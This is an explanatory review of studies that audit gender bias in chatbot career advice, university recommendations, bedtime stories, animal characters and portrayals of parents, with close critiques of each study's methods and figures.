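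In Catalan, unlike in the other languages, ChatGPT suggested science more often to girls than to boys, and architecture slightly more often. It still suggested technology and engineering more often to boys, so boys received more STEM suggestions overall.

In Hindi, ChatGPT suggested "teacher" much more often to girls, and "professor" and jobs in finance more often to boys. But it suggested both medicine and nursing more often to girls. Hindi had the largest STEM gap of the four languages, possibly because the prompt's grammar, and not just the child's name, revealed the child's gender.

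Broad career categories can hide differences between the suggestions for girls and boys. In the English lists for 10-year-olds, girls and boys got similar numbers of suggestions for specialised doctors (24 and 25.5), but 13 of the girls' suggestions were paediatricians, compared with 3 of the boys'. Most of the rest were surgeons.

The way jobs are categorized can also create a difference between girls and boys, or at least shift it. Chatbots suggested science jobs about equally often to girls and boys at age 10 but much more often to boys at 15, while environmental jobs came to be suggested almost only to girls. Due and colleagues speculate that "environmental scientist", which they counted as science, may have been replaced by "environmental activist", which they didn't. The two extreme lists fit this idea, since Aiden's includes "environmental scientist" and Isabella's includes "environmental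 activist". Similarly, they gave a virtual reality "developer" a full point for technology but a virtual reality "designer" only half a point. Part of the STEM gap may therefore come from job titles rather than fields, although a less technical-sounding title could also matter to a child.

### Students who have already chosen a subject

Due and colleagues considered adding a favourite school subject or a hobby to the prompt but decided against it because this detail dominated the answers. When the favourite subject was mathematics, all ten suggestions were in mathematics. This suggests that a child's name influences the suggestions most when the prompt says little else about the child. A girl who says she likes maths may get much the same list as a boy who does, but a girl who doesn't yet know what she likes is more likely to get stereotyped suggestions.

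*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of smaller models, found that gender could affect recommendations even after the user had given a background. In each prompt, a fictional final-year undergraduate asked which three universities and master's programmes to apply for. The students described themselves as male, female or transgender and gave one of 40 nationalities and one of three economic classes, for 360 profiles in total. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B answered each prompt ten times.

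When the prompt gave no academic background, the models steered men toward engineering and computer science, women toward social sciences and development studies, and transgender students toward gender studies and social work. Even when the prompt described a strong record in engineering, with a distinction and excellent internships, women and transgender students still got many suggestions in social policy. Nothing in that prompt except the student's gender suggested an interest in policy, though an engineer may well have one.

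Shailya and colleagues also scored how well the programmes matched the student's interests. They sorted interests and programmes into five broad subject areas, such as engineering and technology, and used another model to label the programmes. If Tₛ is the set of areas for the student and Tᵤ the set for the university's programmes, then:

alignment = |Tₛ ∩ Tᵤ| / |Tₛ ∪ Tᵤ|

For a student interested only in engineering, a programme labelled engineering scores 1, one labelled engineering and natural sciences scores 0.5, and one in social sciences scores 0.

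| Student | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Female | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Men got the best match from all three models, but the exact scores are somewhat doubtful. In a balanced design, the average over the three genders should equal the average over the three economic classes, because both cover the same profiles. Llama's averages are 0.70 over genders and 0.63 over classes, a difference about two thirds as large as its gap between men and women. Some scores may have come from a different set of prompts or left out unusable answers.

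Llama and Gemma recommended universities of nearly the same rank to women and men, and Mistral recommended slightly higher-ranked ones to women. Students' economic class affected the recommendations much more than their gender. On a scale where 1 is the top of the world rankings, Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students who called themselves high-class and 0.57 for those who said low-class.

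A chatbot's suggestions can differ between two prompts for reasons other than stereotypes. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) describes a course recommender whose suggestions changed when students mentioned their race, sexuality or birth sex. It recommended one computing course about 80% of the time to a white student and never to a Black student. The paper argues that such jumps are unrelated to learned social bias. On this view, a few courses fit a query so well that they attract most of the recommendations, and a small change in wording can change which courses those are. That could explain a jump in a single course, but it is a poor explanation for the results of Due and colleagues, because random jumps wouldn't favour boys' names in four languages.

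### How much information women and men get

A chatbot could also suggest the same careers to everyone but explain them more fully to one gender. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, tested this with 434 questions that people had asked on Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch, including 79 about education and 129 about jobs. They made a male and a female version of each question. One came from a 27-year-old biology graduate who hoped to get into medical school, and the female version added "for a woman".

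They measured the information in an answer mainly by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the answer's words that are x, and the sum runs over all the different words. With logarithms to base 2, an answer of ten different words has an entropy of 3.3 bits, while one that uses five words twice each has an entropy of 2.3 bits. More varied answers score higher, but longer ones usually do too, so Prabhune and colleagues added two measures of vocabulary that depend less on length.

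Entropy doesn't measure whether the advice is good or stereotyped. A list of ten caring jobs can have the same entropy as a list of ten engineering jobs. It is also somewhat unclear what the program measured, because one of the paper's algorithms calculates entropy from characters instead of words.

An average for a whole category can hide differences on single questions. If a chatbot gave women fuller answers about nursing courses and men fuller answers about engineering courses, its answers about education could be equally full on average for both. But a woman who asked only about engineering would still get a less complete answer than a man would.

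Prabhune and colleagues found almost no difference between the answers for women and men at the level of whole categories. They ran 48 tests, covering four topics, four models and three measures. Only one had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. In that test, GPT-4 Turbo's answers about education had higher entropy for women. However, the tests could have missed a small but consistent difference because they compared all the women's answers with all the men's without pairing the two versions of each question.

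For single questions, they collected 50 answers to each version. This is the share of questions on which entropy differed significantly between women and men:

| Model | Education | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3% | 5% |

About 5% of questions would show a significant difference by chance, so most of these figures are unremarkable. The clear exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo on jobs, where 40 of the 129 questions showed a significant difference. The version of ChatGPT that Due and colleagues tested also ran on GPT-3.5.

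Prabhune and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the answers for men and women differ substantially on most individual questions. Their evidence is that GPT-4o, when asked which of two answers contained more information, picked one in at least 93% of pairs. It picked Llama 3's answers for men in 70% of the comparisons on education and 71% on jobs, but it picked GPT-4 Turbo's answers for women slightly more often on education.

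This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same prompt also differ, and the judge would probably pick a winner between those too. In the published procedure, the man's answer also always came first. If GPT-4o tends to pick the first text, men would win more often even without any bias in the answers. Order alone doesn't easily explain why Llama 3's results were so much more lopsided than GPT-4 Turbo's, but swapping the texts in half of the comparisons would have shown how much the order mattered.

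Some of the most worrying differences are in individual answers. In one education example, OpenAI's models suggested PhD-level courses to a man and less demanding ones to a woman. In a job example, Llama 3 quoted higher median salaries to a man than to a woman. These examples don't show how common the problem is, because Prabhune and colleagues selected them to illustrate it.

The proposed remedy is to have the model answer both the male and female versions of a question and merge the answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the merged answer had higher entropy than either original for 78% of the male versions of the education questions, as one would expect from a text that combines two others. Merging would give women and men the same suggestions, but if the list combined both stereotypes, users would still have to choose between them.

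### Audits from 2026

*Illusion of Equality* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy LLYC, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. LLYC asked five models questions on behalf of young people aged 16 to 25 in 12 countries. The models recommended engineering twice as often to males as to females. They suggested health careers to females three times as insistently as to males, and steered females toward social sciences up to three times as often. When young people asked whether they could earn money doing what they loved, the models suggested options such as graphic design or an online business to boys, and fashion and dance content to girls.

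LLYC gives ratios without the underlying percentages, so "twice as often" could mean 40% against 20% or 4% against 2%. It also reports 9,600 answers, although putting 100 open questions to five models for 12 countries, two age groups and two genders would produce 24,000. The models must have answered only some of the combinations, and LLYC doesn't explain which.

One of its results, relevant to the entropy study, is that young women interested in STEM got answers up to 1,000 characters longer than others did, because the models added warnings and advice on resilience. A girl who asks about engineering and gets an extra paragraph on coping with a hostile environment may well find the field less inviting, even though her answer would score higher on a simple measure of quantity.

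Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report from October, described a test of ChatGPT 5.3 by the children's rights organisation Plan International. ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing or childcare to girls and careers such as doctor or firefighter to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. The testers used a private browser window so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers. The news report gives no counts, so the pattern could be frequent or rare. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 responses in which the same job candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender.

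The stereotypes in these reports differ slightly from those in the 2023 lists. In Due and colleagues' English and Danish lists, doctor and nurse appeared about equally often for girls and boys, whereas health careers are prominent in both 2026 audits. The models may have changed, but LLYC and Plan International asked different questions and told the models the user's gender more directly than a name does, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2023.

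Law doesn't fit the usual division either. Due and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested it more to girls, and in the English lists for 10-year-olds, it suggested law only to girls. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the base model Apertus-8B. When completing a sentence about a graduate who "wants to become a", the model favored "nurse" and "teacher" for female names and "professional" and athletic careers for male ones. But "lawyer" was also more probable for female names, by about 60 to 40.

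### Parents, teachers and classmates

Due and colleagues themselves point out that chatbots are not the only source of stereotyped career advice. They cite a 2015 OECD report, which found that parents are more likely to expect their sons than their daughters to have a STEM career, even when the children do equally well in maths. If a girl would otherwise have asked her parents, they write, ChatGPT might be "the better of two bad options".

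Young people's advice to each other can also depend on gender. In *Stephen versus Stephanie?* (Lekfuangfu and Lordan, 2026), UK pupils aged 15 and 16 recommended university subjects and careers to an invented peer. Changing only the peer's gender changed their recommendations, by 11 percentage points in one comparison. Children also absorb gender stereotypes early. Science in School (2026) cites a 2017 study in which girls from the age of six were more likely to consider boys "really, really smart" than to say the same of other girls.

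These studies don't show whether parents or chatbots are more biased, because they measured different things. The OECD asked what parents expected, Lekfuangfu and Lordan asked pupils for recommendations, and Due and colleagues counted jobs in a list. A fair comparison would put the same question to parents and the chatbot and count their answers the same way.

Due and colleagues reply that people expect other people to be biased and notice bias more easily in them than in a large AI model. This argument is convincing when the user is a child. A daughter may know her father's opinions and can ask him why he never mentions engineering. ChatGPT began Lily's list by telling her that she could be anything she set her mind to, and the list included an engineer and an astronaut. Nobody could see a bias in that list without comparing it with many lists for boys.

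Researchers can test a chatbot for bias more directly than they can test a person. Due and colleagues changed only the name in more than a thousand prompts, each in a fresh chat. A teacher asked to advise Emma and Noah eight times each would soon guess the purpose of the test. To avoid this problem, Lekfuangfu and Lordan had to compare many respondents, which shows how pupils behave on average but not how biased any one of them is.

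The reply also relies on a survey in which only 2% of Americans who worried about AI mentioned bias. Pew published it in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It shows that few people had bias in mind at the time, but it doesn't show that they couldn't recognise it.

The number of children the chatbot reaches is a stronger reason to worry about it, even if parents are just as biased. Parents and teachers differ, so a girl whose father never mentions engineering may have a physics teacher who does. Children who use the same chatbot get suggestions with the same bias, whatever their family or school. A developer who corrected that bias could also change the advice for all of them at once.

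## Bedtime stories written for daughters and for sons

Children too young to ask a chatbot about careers may still hear stories written by one. Google's Gemini Storybook, for example, makes illustrated children's stories from a parent's or teacher's prompt (University of Washington, 2026). A parent who asks for a bedtime story for a daughter has told the chatbot nothing about what she likes. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Once Upon a Bias* that, in that case, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the story. Their baseline is therefore no difference between stories for daughters and sons.

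### 67,200 requests for a story

Each prompt in the audit named a narrator, the country the family came from and the child's gender, and asked for a story of 100 to 200 words. The 12 narrators included parents, grandparents, older siblings, a nanny, a teacher and a family doctor. The audit covered 35 countries and two genders, and ran every prompt five times on each of 16 models, for a total of 67,200 outputs. A filter removed refusals, failed outputs and very short texts, which left 62,873 stories.

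The exact wording of the prompt is again a little uncertain. Muthukumarana and colleagues write of "daughter" and "son" throughout, but their printed template puts the child's gender before the word "child". The models may therefore have read "my female child", a phrase that few parents would write and that draws attention to gender. The methods section also mentions a main character and a clear moral, but neither is in the template.

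A program then counted words from fixed lists. The agency and communion lists come from *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019), which developed and validated them over four studies. Other lists covered sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, family and career. The program skipped negated words, so "not brave" didn't count as brave. It didn't distinguish between characters, so the word "bold" describing a grandmother in a story for a boy added to the boys' total.

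### Measuring the difference

The main measure is the log-rate ratio. A rate is the number of matching words per 1,000 words of story, and

G = ln(rate in stories for sons / rate in stories for daughters)

G is 0 when the rates are equal, positive when a type of word is more common in stories for sons, and negative when it is more common in stories for daughters. Agency words had a rate of 32.14 for daughters and 34.88 for sons, so G = ln(34.88/32.14) ≈ 0.082. Since e^0.082 ≈ 1.085, the rate was about 8.5% higher for sons. Communion words had a rate of 49.33 for daughters and 46.00 for sons, so G ≈ −0.070.

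The filter removed more stories from some models than from others, which could distort a simple comparison of totals. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore also fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts:

ln E[C] = ln L + α + θx

Here E[C] is the expected number of matching words, L is the total length of the stories, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. Each combination of model, country and narrator has its own constant α, so the comparison is always between a daughter and a son with the same model, country and narrator. Changing x from −1 to +1 adds 2θ to the logarithm, so the adjusted G is 2θ. The adjustment hardly changed G, which was 0.082 for agency and −0.069 for communion after adjustment.

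Subtracting one adjusted effect from the other shows how the balance between the two types of word shifts:

0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, and e^0.151 ≈ 1.163

The ratio of agency words to communion words is thus 16.3% higher in stories for sons. The unadjusted rates give a similar difference, with about 0.65 agency words per communion word for daughters and 0.76 for sons. The difference in the ratio is larger than the change in either rate alone because stories for sons have more agency words and fewer communion words.

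| Words about | Rate for daughters | Rate for sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

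Most of the table fits the stereotypes, but the results for morality don't. Psychologists usually count morality as part of warmth, yet words for good morals were slightly more common in stories for sons, and words for bad morals were 19.0% more common. Perhaps stories for boys have more villains. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) found that helping, another warm behavior, was more typical of male characters in old fairy tales, who often support their mothers or assist someone on a quest.

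The 112% career figure means very little. It rests on 320 matches in the whole corpus, or about one for every 196 stories, and the rates imply that roughly 100 were in stories for daughters and 220 in stories for sons. Stories by GPT-4.1 and two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had none. The list of career words has only eight, which *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives as executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business and career. Jobs one might expect in a bedtime story, such as baker or fisherman, wouldn't count, so the figure is no evidence about which jobs the characters have.

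### A small difference that almost never reverses

The counts and rates imply an average of about 186 words per story. At that length, a story for a son would have 6.5 agency words, compared with 6.0 for a daughter, and 8.6 communion words, compared with 9.2. Both differences are about half a word.

A reader could not spot this difference in a single story. If the number of agency words varied between stories only as much as a Poisson distribution implies, a randomly chosen story for a son would contain more of them than one for a daughter only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Real stories probably vary more, which would bring the figure closer to 50%.

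The balance nevertheless shifted towards agency for sons in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories to assess, and it did so in each of the five runs. The shift was statistically significant in 14 of them after correction for the number of tests. The exception, Mistral 7B, had a shift of 0.025 with a confidence interval from −0.022 to 0.067. Pooled over models, the rates of both agency and communion words moved in the expected direction for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries, although some individual combinations of model and country went the other way.

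Models can reach a similar balance of agency and communion words in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words. A developer who wanted to correct the pattern would need to know which of these differences a model shows.

The shift was much larger than average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the audit. It was 0.402, which means the model's ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons. Ten of the 16 models date from 2024, and many are small enough to run on a home computer, so the average mostly describes models that fewer parents are likely to use now. One model doesn't establish a trend, but this result is hardly evidence that the difference disappears as models improve.

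Muthukumarana and colleagues compared four pairs of narrators, such as mother and father, and found similar gaps in agency and communion between sons and daughters whichever of the two told the story. The exception was sociability words, which were 11% less common for sons than for daughters in stories told by women and 18% less common in stories told by men. This gap was widest when a father told the story.

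### What readers saw in the stories

To check whether the word counts reflected what the stories emphasized, three people read 50 matched pairs, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. For each pair, they judged which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family, on a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.76 and 0.80 for everything except work, where the raters could compare only 13 pairs.

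The raters agreed much less with the word counts:

| Emphasis on | Correlation between raters and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.044 |

The correlation between word counts and raters' scores was clearly above zero only for communion. The word lists may have missed agency in the stories because it lies in the plot, as happened with Wan and Chang's two biographies. Chance is a less likely explanation. It inevitably causes some disagreement, because a story with six agency words can easily have two more or two fewer, but communion counts tracked the raters well even though a typical story has only about nine communion words.

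The warmth half of the 16.3% headline result is therefore more trustworthy than the agency half. Stories for sons contain fewer warm words, and readers can tell when a story is less warm. Stories for sons also contain more agency words, but it isn't known whether their heroes do more. The true gap in what characters do could be larger than 8.5%, smaller or absent. The 13% rise in ability words has even less support. Muthukumarana and colleagues similarly interpret their large-scale results mainly as differences in language.

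The raters' average scores for the same 50 pairs would show more directly whether people find the stories for sons more agentic, but Muthukumarana and colleagues report only how well the scores agree with each other and with the counts. With 50 pairs, only a fairly large difference would have stood out. All three raters were Sri Lankan engineers aged 18 to 25, so parents elsewhere might read the stories differently.

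They also asked a GPT-6 model to rate the pairs. Its agreement with the human ratings was poor to moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect), so a chatbot can't yet replace human readers in this task.

There is no human baseline for the stories themselves, so we don't know whether the chatbots' half-word difference is larger or smaller than the difference in parents' own stories. Parents who make up stories may also give sons more adventures, and many printed stories focus heavily on male characters. In the collection behind *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, men and boys account for 69% of the 33,577 events that involve a male or female character.

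### Swapping a daughter for a son inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in every layer. Muthukumarana and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the child's gender from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with 28 layers. They trained it on prompts for some countries and tested it on prompts for others. Its accuracy was 99.75% at layer 7, 99.87% at layer 14 and 100% at layer 21.

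High accuracy is expected, since the prompt states the gender. It shows that the information is available at that point, but not that the model uses it to choose words. To test this, the researchers swapped the last token's activations between matching prompts for a son and a daughter. If these activations carried the stereotype, a son's story should have fewer agency words and more communion words after the swap.

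The researchers compared each swap with a random change of the same size, because any disturbance of the activations might change a story. They used 96 combinations of country and narrator, with five stories for each version. None of the 12 comparisons came close to significance after correction.

The experiment could have detected a large effect. Without any intervention, this model used 4.83 more agency words and 8.99 fewer communion words per 1,000 in stories for sons than in those for daughters. A swap that transferred the whole pattern would have changed the rates by about that much. The confidence intervals rule this out, because they extend to only about half of the agency gap and a fifth of the communion gap.

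The child's gender may still influence the story. The swap changed one token in one layer and left the word for the child's gender in the prompt. A language model can draw on every earlier token when it generates a new one, so it could have used that word again. The result is more useful as a warning that editing one spot in a model may not remove the stereotype.

### Hair, flowers and dragons

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) listed the hero's attributes, because word counts over a whole story can't show how the hero is described. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral for bedtime stories with prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other prompts added a nationality, an ethnicity or a religion, and some said "child" instead of "daughter" or "son". They had 5,531 stories after removing four in other languages. Two people annotated 1,000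 of these, and GPT-4o annotated the rest.

Their best-known result is that appearance-related attributes were 55.26% more common for girls than for boys. They don't give the two underlying rates. Across all the stories, 12.7% of the attributes were physical, so if the 55.26% figure refers to that category, the rates might be about 10% for boys and 15% for girls. The heroine would still be described mostly by her feelings, thoughts and morals. The category is also rather broad, because it includes a "soft and gentle voice", which describes manner as much as looks.

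The attributes most associated with daughters were "hair", "black", "gentle" and "imaginative". For sons, they were "young", "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". In the full text, "flower", "garden" and "love" were associated with daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" with sons. These associations are weak. The strongest, between "flower" and daughters, was a correlation of 0.15, which explains about 2% of the variation in the child's gender. The family's origin changed the stories far more than the child's gender did. The correlation between "desert" and a Middle Eastern parent was 0.87.

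The settings differed too. GPT-4o labelled the characters as wealthy in 7.75% of stories for daughters, compared with 3.36% for sons and 3.09% for a "child". Princesses may be the reason, since Rooein and colleagues trace the wealth in stories for Iranian and Egyptian families to royal figures. Magical places were also more common for daughters (20.4% against 15.0%) and mountains more common for sons (23.9% against 19.4%). The table with these figures contains a mistake, because its rows for three religions match those for three parental roles to the last decimal.

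Stories for daughters were also slightly more similar to one another than stories for sons were. Rooein and colleagues compared the meaning of stories from the same kind of prompt and found an average similarity of 52% for daughters and 48% for sons.

To look for less obvious signs of gender, Rooein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a story's text whether the prompt had said "daughter", "son" or "child". It was right 57.7% of the time, and 66.0% of the time for GPT-4o's stories, where guessing would give about 33%. These results may reflect only the hero's gender rather than hidden stereotypes. The researchers first deleted the words "girl", "boy" and "child", but they mention no other deletions. If names and pronouns remained, and the hero always had the same gender as the child, a classifier could identify every daughter and son story from "she" and "he" alone, and it would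 be right about 67% of the time even if it got every story in the third group wrong.

### The same stories in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo et al., 2026) extended the design to English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. Each prompt was a parent's request for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child, and gave a nationality, a religion and a social class. Native speakers adapted the prompt to each language. Running 2,916 versions of the prompt five times in each language on three small open models produced 349,920 stories.

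A larger model extracted adjectives, settings and cultural references from each story. Human annotators checked 800 stories and found that the text at least partly supported 85.6% of the extracted items. Ouyang and colleagues then compared the results for boys and girls using a log ratio similar to the one in *Once Upon a Bias*.

Both models with 8 billion parameters used communal descriptions more often for girls in every language tested. The pattern for boys differed by model. Llama 3.1 gave boys more agentic descriptions, particularly in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen 3 gave them more words about intellect, such as "wise" and "clever", particularly in Arabic and Russian. It also set more of the boys' stories in forests and by rivers, and more of the girls' stories in kitchens and gardens. Ouyang and colleagues chart the ratios without stating the values, which makes them hard to compare with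 the 6.7% and 8.5% in English.

Communion also gives the steadier result in this study, which makes the English finding about communion more credible. The two studies used different word categories and mostly different models, although both included Llama 3.1 8B.

The third model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed hardly any difference between girls and boys. Ouyang and colleagues don't consider it fairer, because it had a small vocabulary and fell back on generic stories, which left less that could differ by gender. A low bias score can therefore result from dull writing.

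English results don't reliably carry over to other languages. Qwen's pattern was similar across most pairs of languages, but Llama 3.1's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and was sometimes the opposite. Someone who tested Llama only in English could be quite wrong about the stories a family using it in Japanese or Arabic would get.

Llama 3.1's adjectives for girls and boys differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but Qwen's did not. Stereotypes might be stronger in the first three languages because they have grammatical gender, which marks the child's gender in many more words. But part of Llama's difference may be only grammatical. A loving girl is "cariñosa" in Spanish and a loving boy is "cariñoso", and the analysis would count these as two different adjectives unless it merged such forms.

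The Swahili results are the least reliable, because only 49% of the stories, and 31% of those by Llama 3.1, were recognisably in Swahili. The analysis left out the rest.

### Who the hero is when nobody mentions a child

Parents don't always say whom a story is for. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for a simple story that a child could understand, without specifying a daughter, son or narrator. They counted male and female words, including names, and calculated the gap as the male share minus the female share. A gap of 0 means an even split, and 1 means all the gendered words are male.

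GPT-4o had a gap of 0.43, so about 72% of its gendered words were male. GPT-4o mini and two larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 were similar. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 was close to balanced, but it wrote the worst stories. GPT-4o was among the models that made most main characters women in the stories about occupations, but that pattern doesn't extend to simple children's stories.

GPT-4o's gap fell by 0.21 on average when the prompt named one stereotypically feminine trait, and rose by 0.10 when it named a stereotypically masculine one. The measure covers every character, so it can't show whether the gossiping or aggressive character was the woman or the man.

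Many heroes of children's stories are animals, which have no obvious gender. For its study of animal stories, *Neutrality Bites* gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and its destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. A program found the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched hand labels for 200 stories.

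GPT-5.1's strong preference for male animals was the most extreme case, but female animals were rare in every model:

| Author | No gender, or "it" | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
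| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 1,327 people, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

The people in the last row were readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who had completed almost the same story in an earlier survey. They also preferred male animals, by about 3 to 1, compared with about 19 to 1 in the models' stories.

Melanie Walsh, the senior author, told the University of Washington that developers may be using neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has "basically erased female animal characters". Ordinary English usage may also explain some of the neutrality, since "it" is a normal pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the stories written by people also left the animal's gender open. But people used "they" for the animal in about 3% of their stories, while the models did so in only two of 23,800.

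The study's claim that neutrality amplifies the presence of male characters needs some qualification. The people wrote only about the river, and in river stories the models made a smaller share of the animals male (31.6%) than the people did (39.8%). Neutral animals replaced some of the males and a much larger share of the females, so 8% of the gendered animals in the models' river stories were female, compared with 25% in the people's. The models were about five times less likely than people to write a female animal in these stories. The study's figure of six times includes the models' stories from the other three settings.

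Cats account for more than half of the female animals, but were female in only 7% of the stories about cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories, or about 0.2%, compared with 11.2% of bear stories written by people.

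## How mothers and fathers are portrayed and judged

Researchers have studied chatbot text about parents much less than chatbot text about jobs. Some audits of occupations cover tens of thousands of texts, while most studies of fictional mothers and fathers rely on a few texts, read closely. Larger audits have examined two related questions: what chatbots advise women and men to ask an employer for, and which spouse they side with in a dispute. No audit of that size seems to have tested everyday parenting advice, such as who should stay home with a sick child.

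### Who cooks breakfast

Sarıkaya and Yılmaz (2024), in *Reflections of ChatGPT on Gender Discourse*, first asked ChatGPT directly how women and men divide tasks and workloads. It answered in gender-neutral language, so they asked for 150-word stories instead, using ten prompts on subjects such as a family's Sunday, a fighting couple, and a brother and sister caring for their elders. They read the stories using critical discourse analysis, which looks for signs of power and inequality in a text.

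The paper concludes that in the ten stories, the kitchen is the woman's domain, while the man handles work outside the home and has authority in the household. It prints all ten, and they only partly support these conclusions.

The best evidence is about care. In one story, Ella and Liam agree to share the care of their ageing parents. Ella comes every morning, manages the medication and cooks, while Liam does repairs, gardens and plays board games with them. Her presence is "warm, reassuring" and his visits bring "laughter and joy". Sarah and Michael divide the work in much the same way in Gross's parenting story.

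Kitchen work is less clearly the woman's job. Sarıkaya and Yılmaz write that the mother makes the children's breakfast on Sunday, but in the story she pours the juice and brews coffee while the father makes pancakes. In the story about parents' daily routine, the father cooks breakfast and takes the children to school, the mother tidies the kitchen, and they make dinner together. Another husband does the cleaning, laundry and shopping.

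Both parents in the daily routine also have jobs. Sarıkaya and Yılmaz say that the women in the stories sacrifice their careers when necessary, but no woman in the ten stories does so.

Their claim about authority depends on some strained readings. They take John's preference for the end of the sofa nearest his snacks to mean that he decides where the couple sits, but he and Emily then choose a drama series, which is closer to her taste than to his. They also infer from the story about cheating that the home is Tom's, because Sarah moves out after his affair. That is possible, but the story presents leaving as her decision.

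They also say that ChatGPT's ideal family has a mother, a father, a boy and a girl. However, only the Sunday story includes a boy and a girl unprompted. The prompts for the other stories with a brother and sister asked for them. The evidence on couples is more consistent, since ChatGPT wrote about a man and a woman whenever the prompt left the couple's genders open.

Ten stories can show that a pattern occurs, but not how often. Sarıkaya and Yılmaz report that repeating a prompt gave similar plots, but they don't count who did what in the repeats. They also don't compare the stories with real households. People's impressions could provide that comparison, since in the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, impressions of who does domestic tasks correlated at 0.94 with outside sources such as polls and health surveys.

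### Stoic fathers

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a slightly larger study, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each with 12 names chosen to suggest different South African communities. In one, the character gets out of bed. In the other, the character has just collected a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. Neither opening mentions a mother or a father, so the models added any parents who appear in the stories.

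According to McKenna and Tshuma, fathers are emotionally restrained in nearly all of the 96 stories, and the models often use the word "stoic". The fathers stand in the shed, smell of engine oil and nod quietly. Mothers cry, hug their children and state the point of the story. In the stories about Black male characters, the father is often dead or gone before the story begins.

These fathers are very different from Gross's Michael, who crawls on the floor and pulls silly faces. This may only be because a toddler and a school-leaver call for different scenes. The mother's role changes less, since she does the feeding and washing in one case and the emotional work in the other. Muthukumarana and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted words in bedtime stories. Fathers' stories for sons had the most agency words, and mothers' stories for daughters had the most communion words.

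McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive rather than definitive. They had one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot. They also don't report how many fathers were stoic or how many mothers cried, so there could be many exceptions to "nearly all".

### Childcare for women, equity for men

Much stronger evidence comes from advice on job negotiations. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) collected 86,000 answers, including the salary advice that Scripps News reported. They varied the candidate's gender and did not mention children, a partner or a wish for more time at home.

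The first part consisted of 6,000 open requests in which managers and management consultants aged 35 or 45 asked for advice. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options or equity and 64% of the mentions of severance packages. These percentages don't show how often each subject came up.

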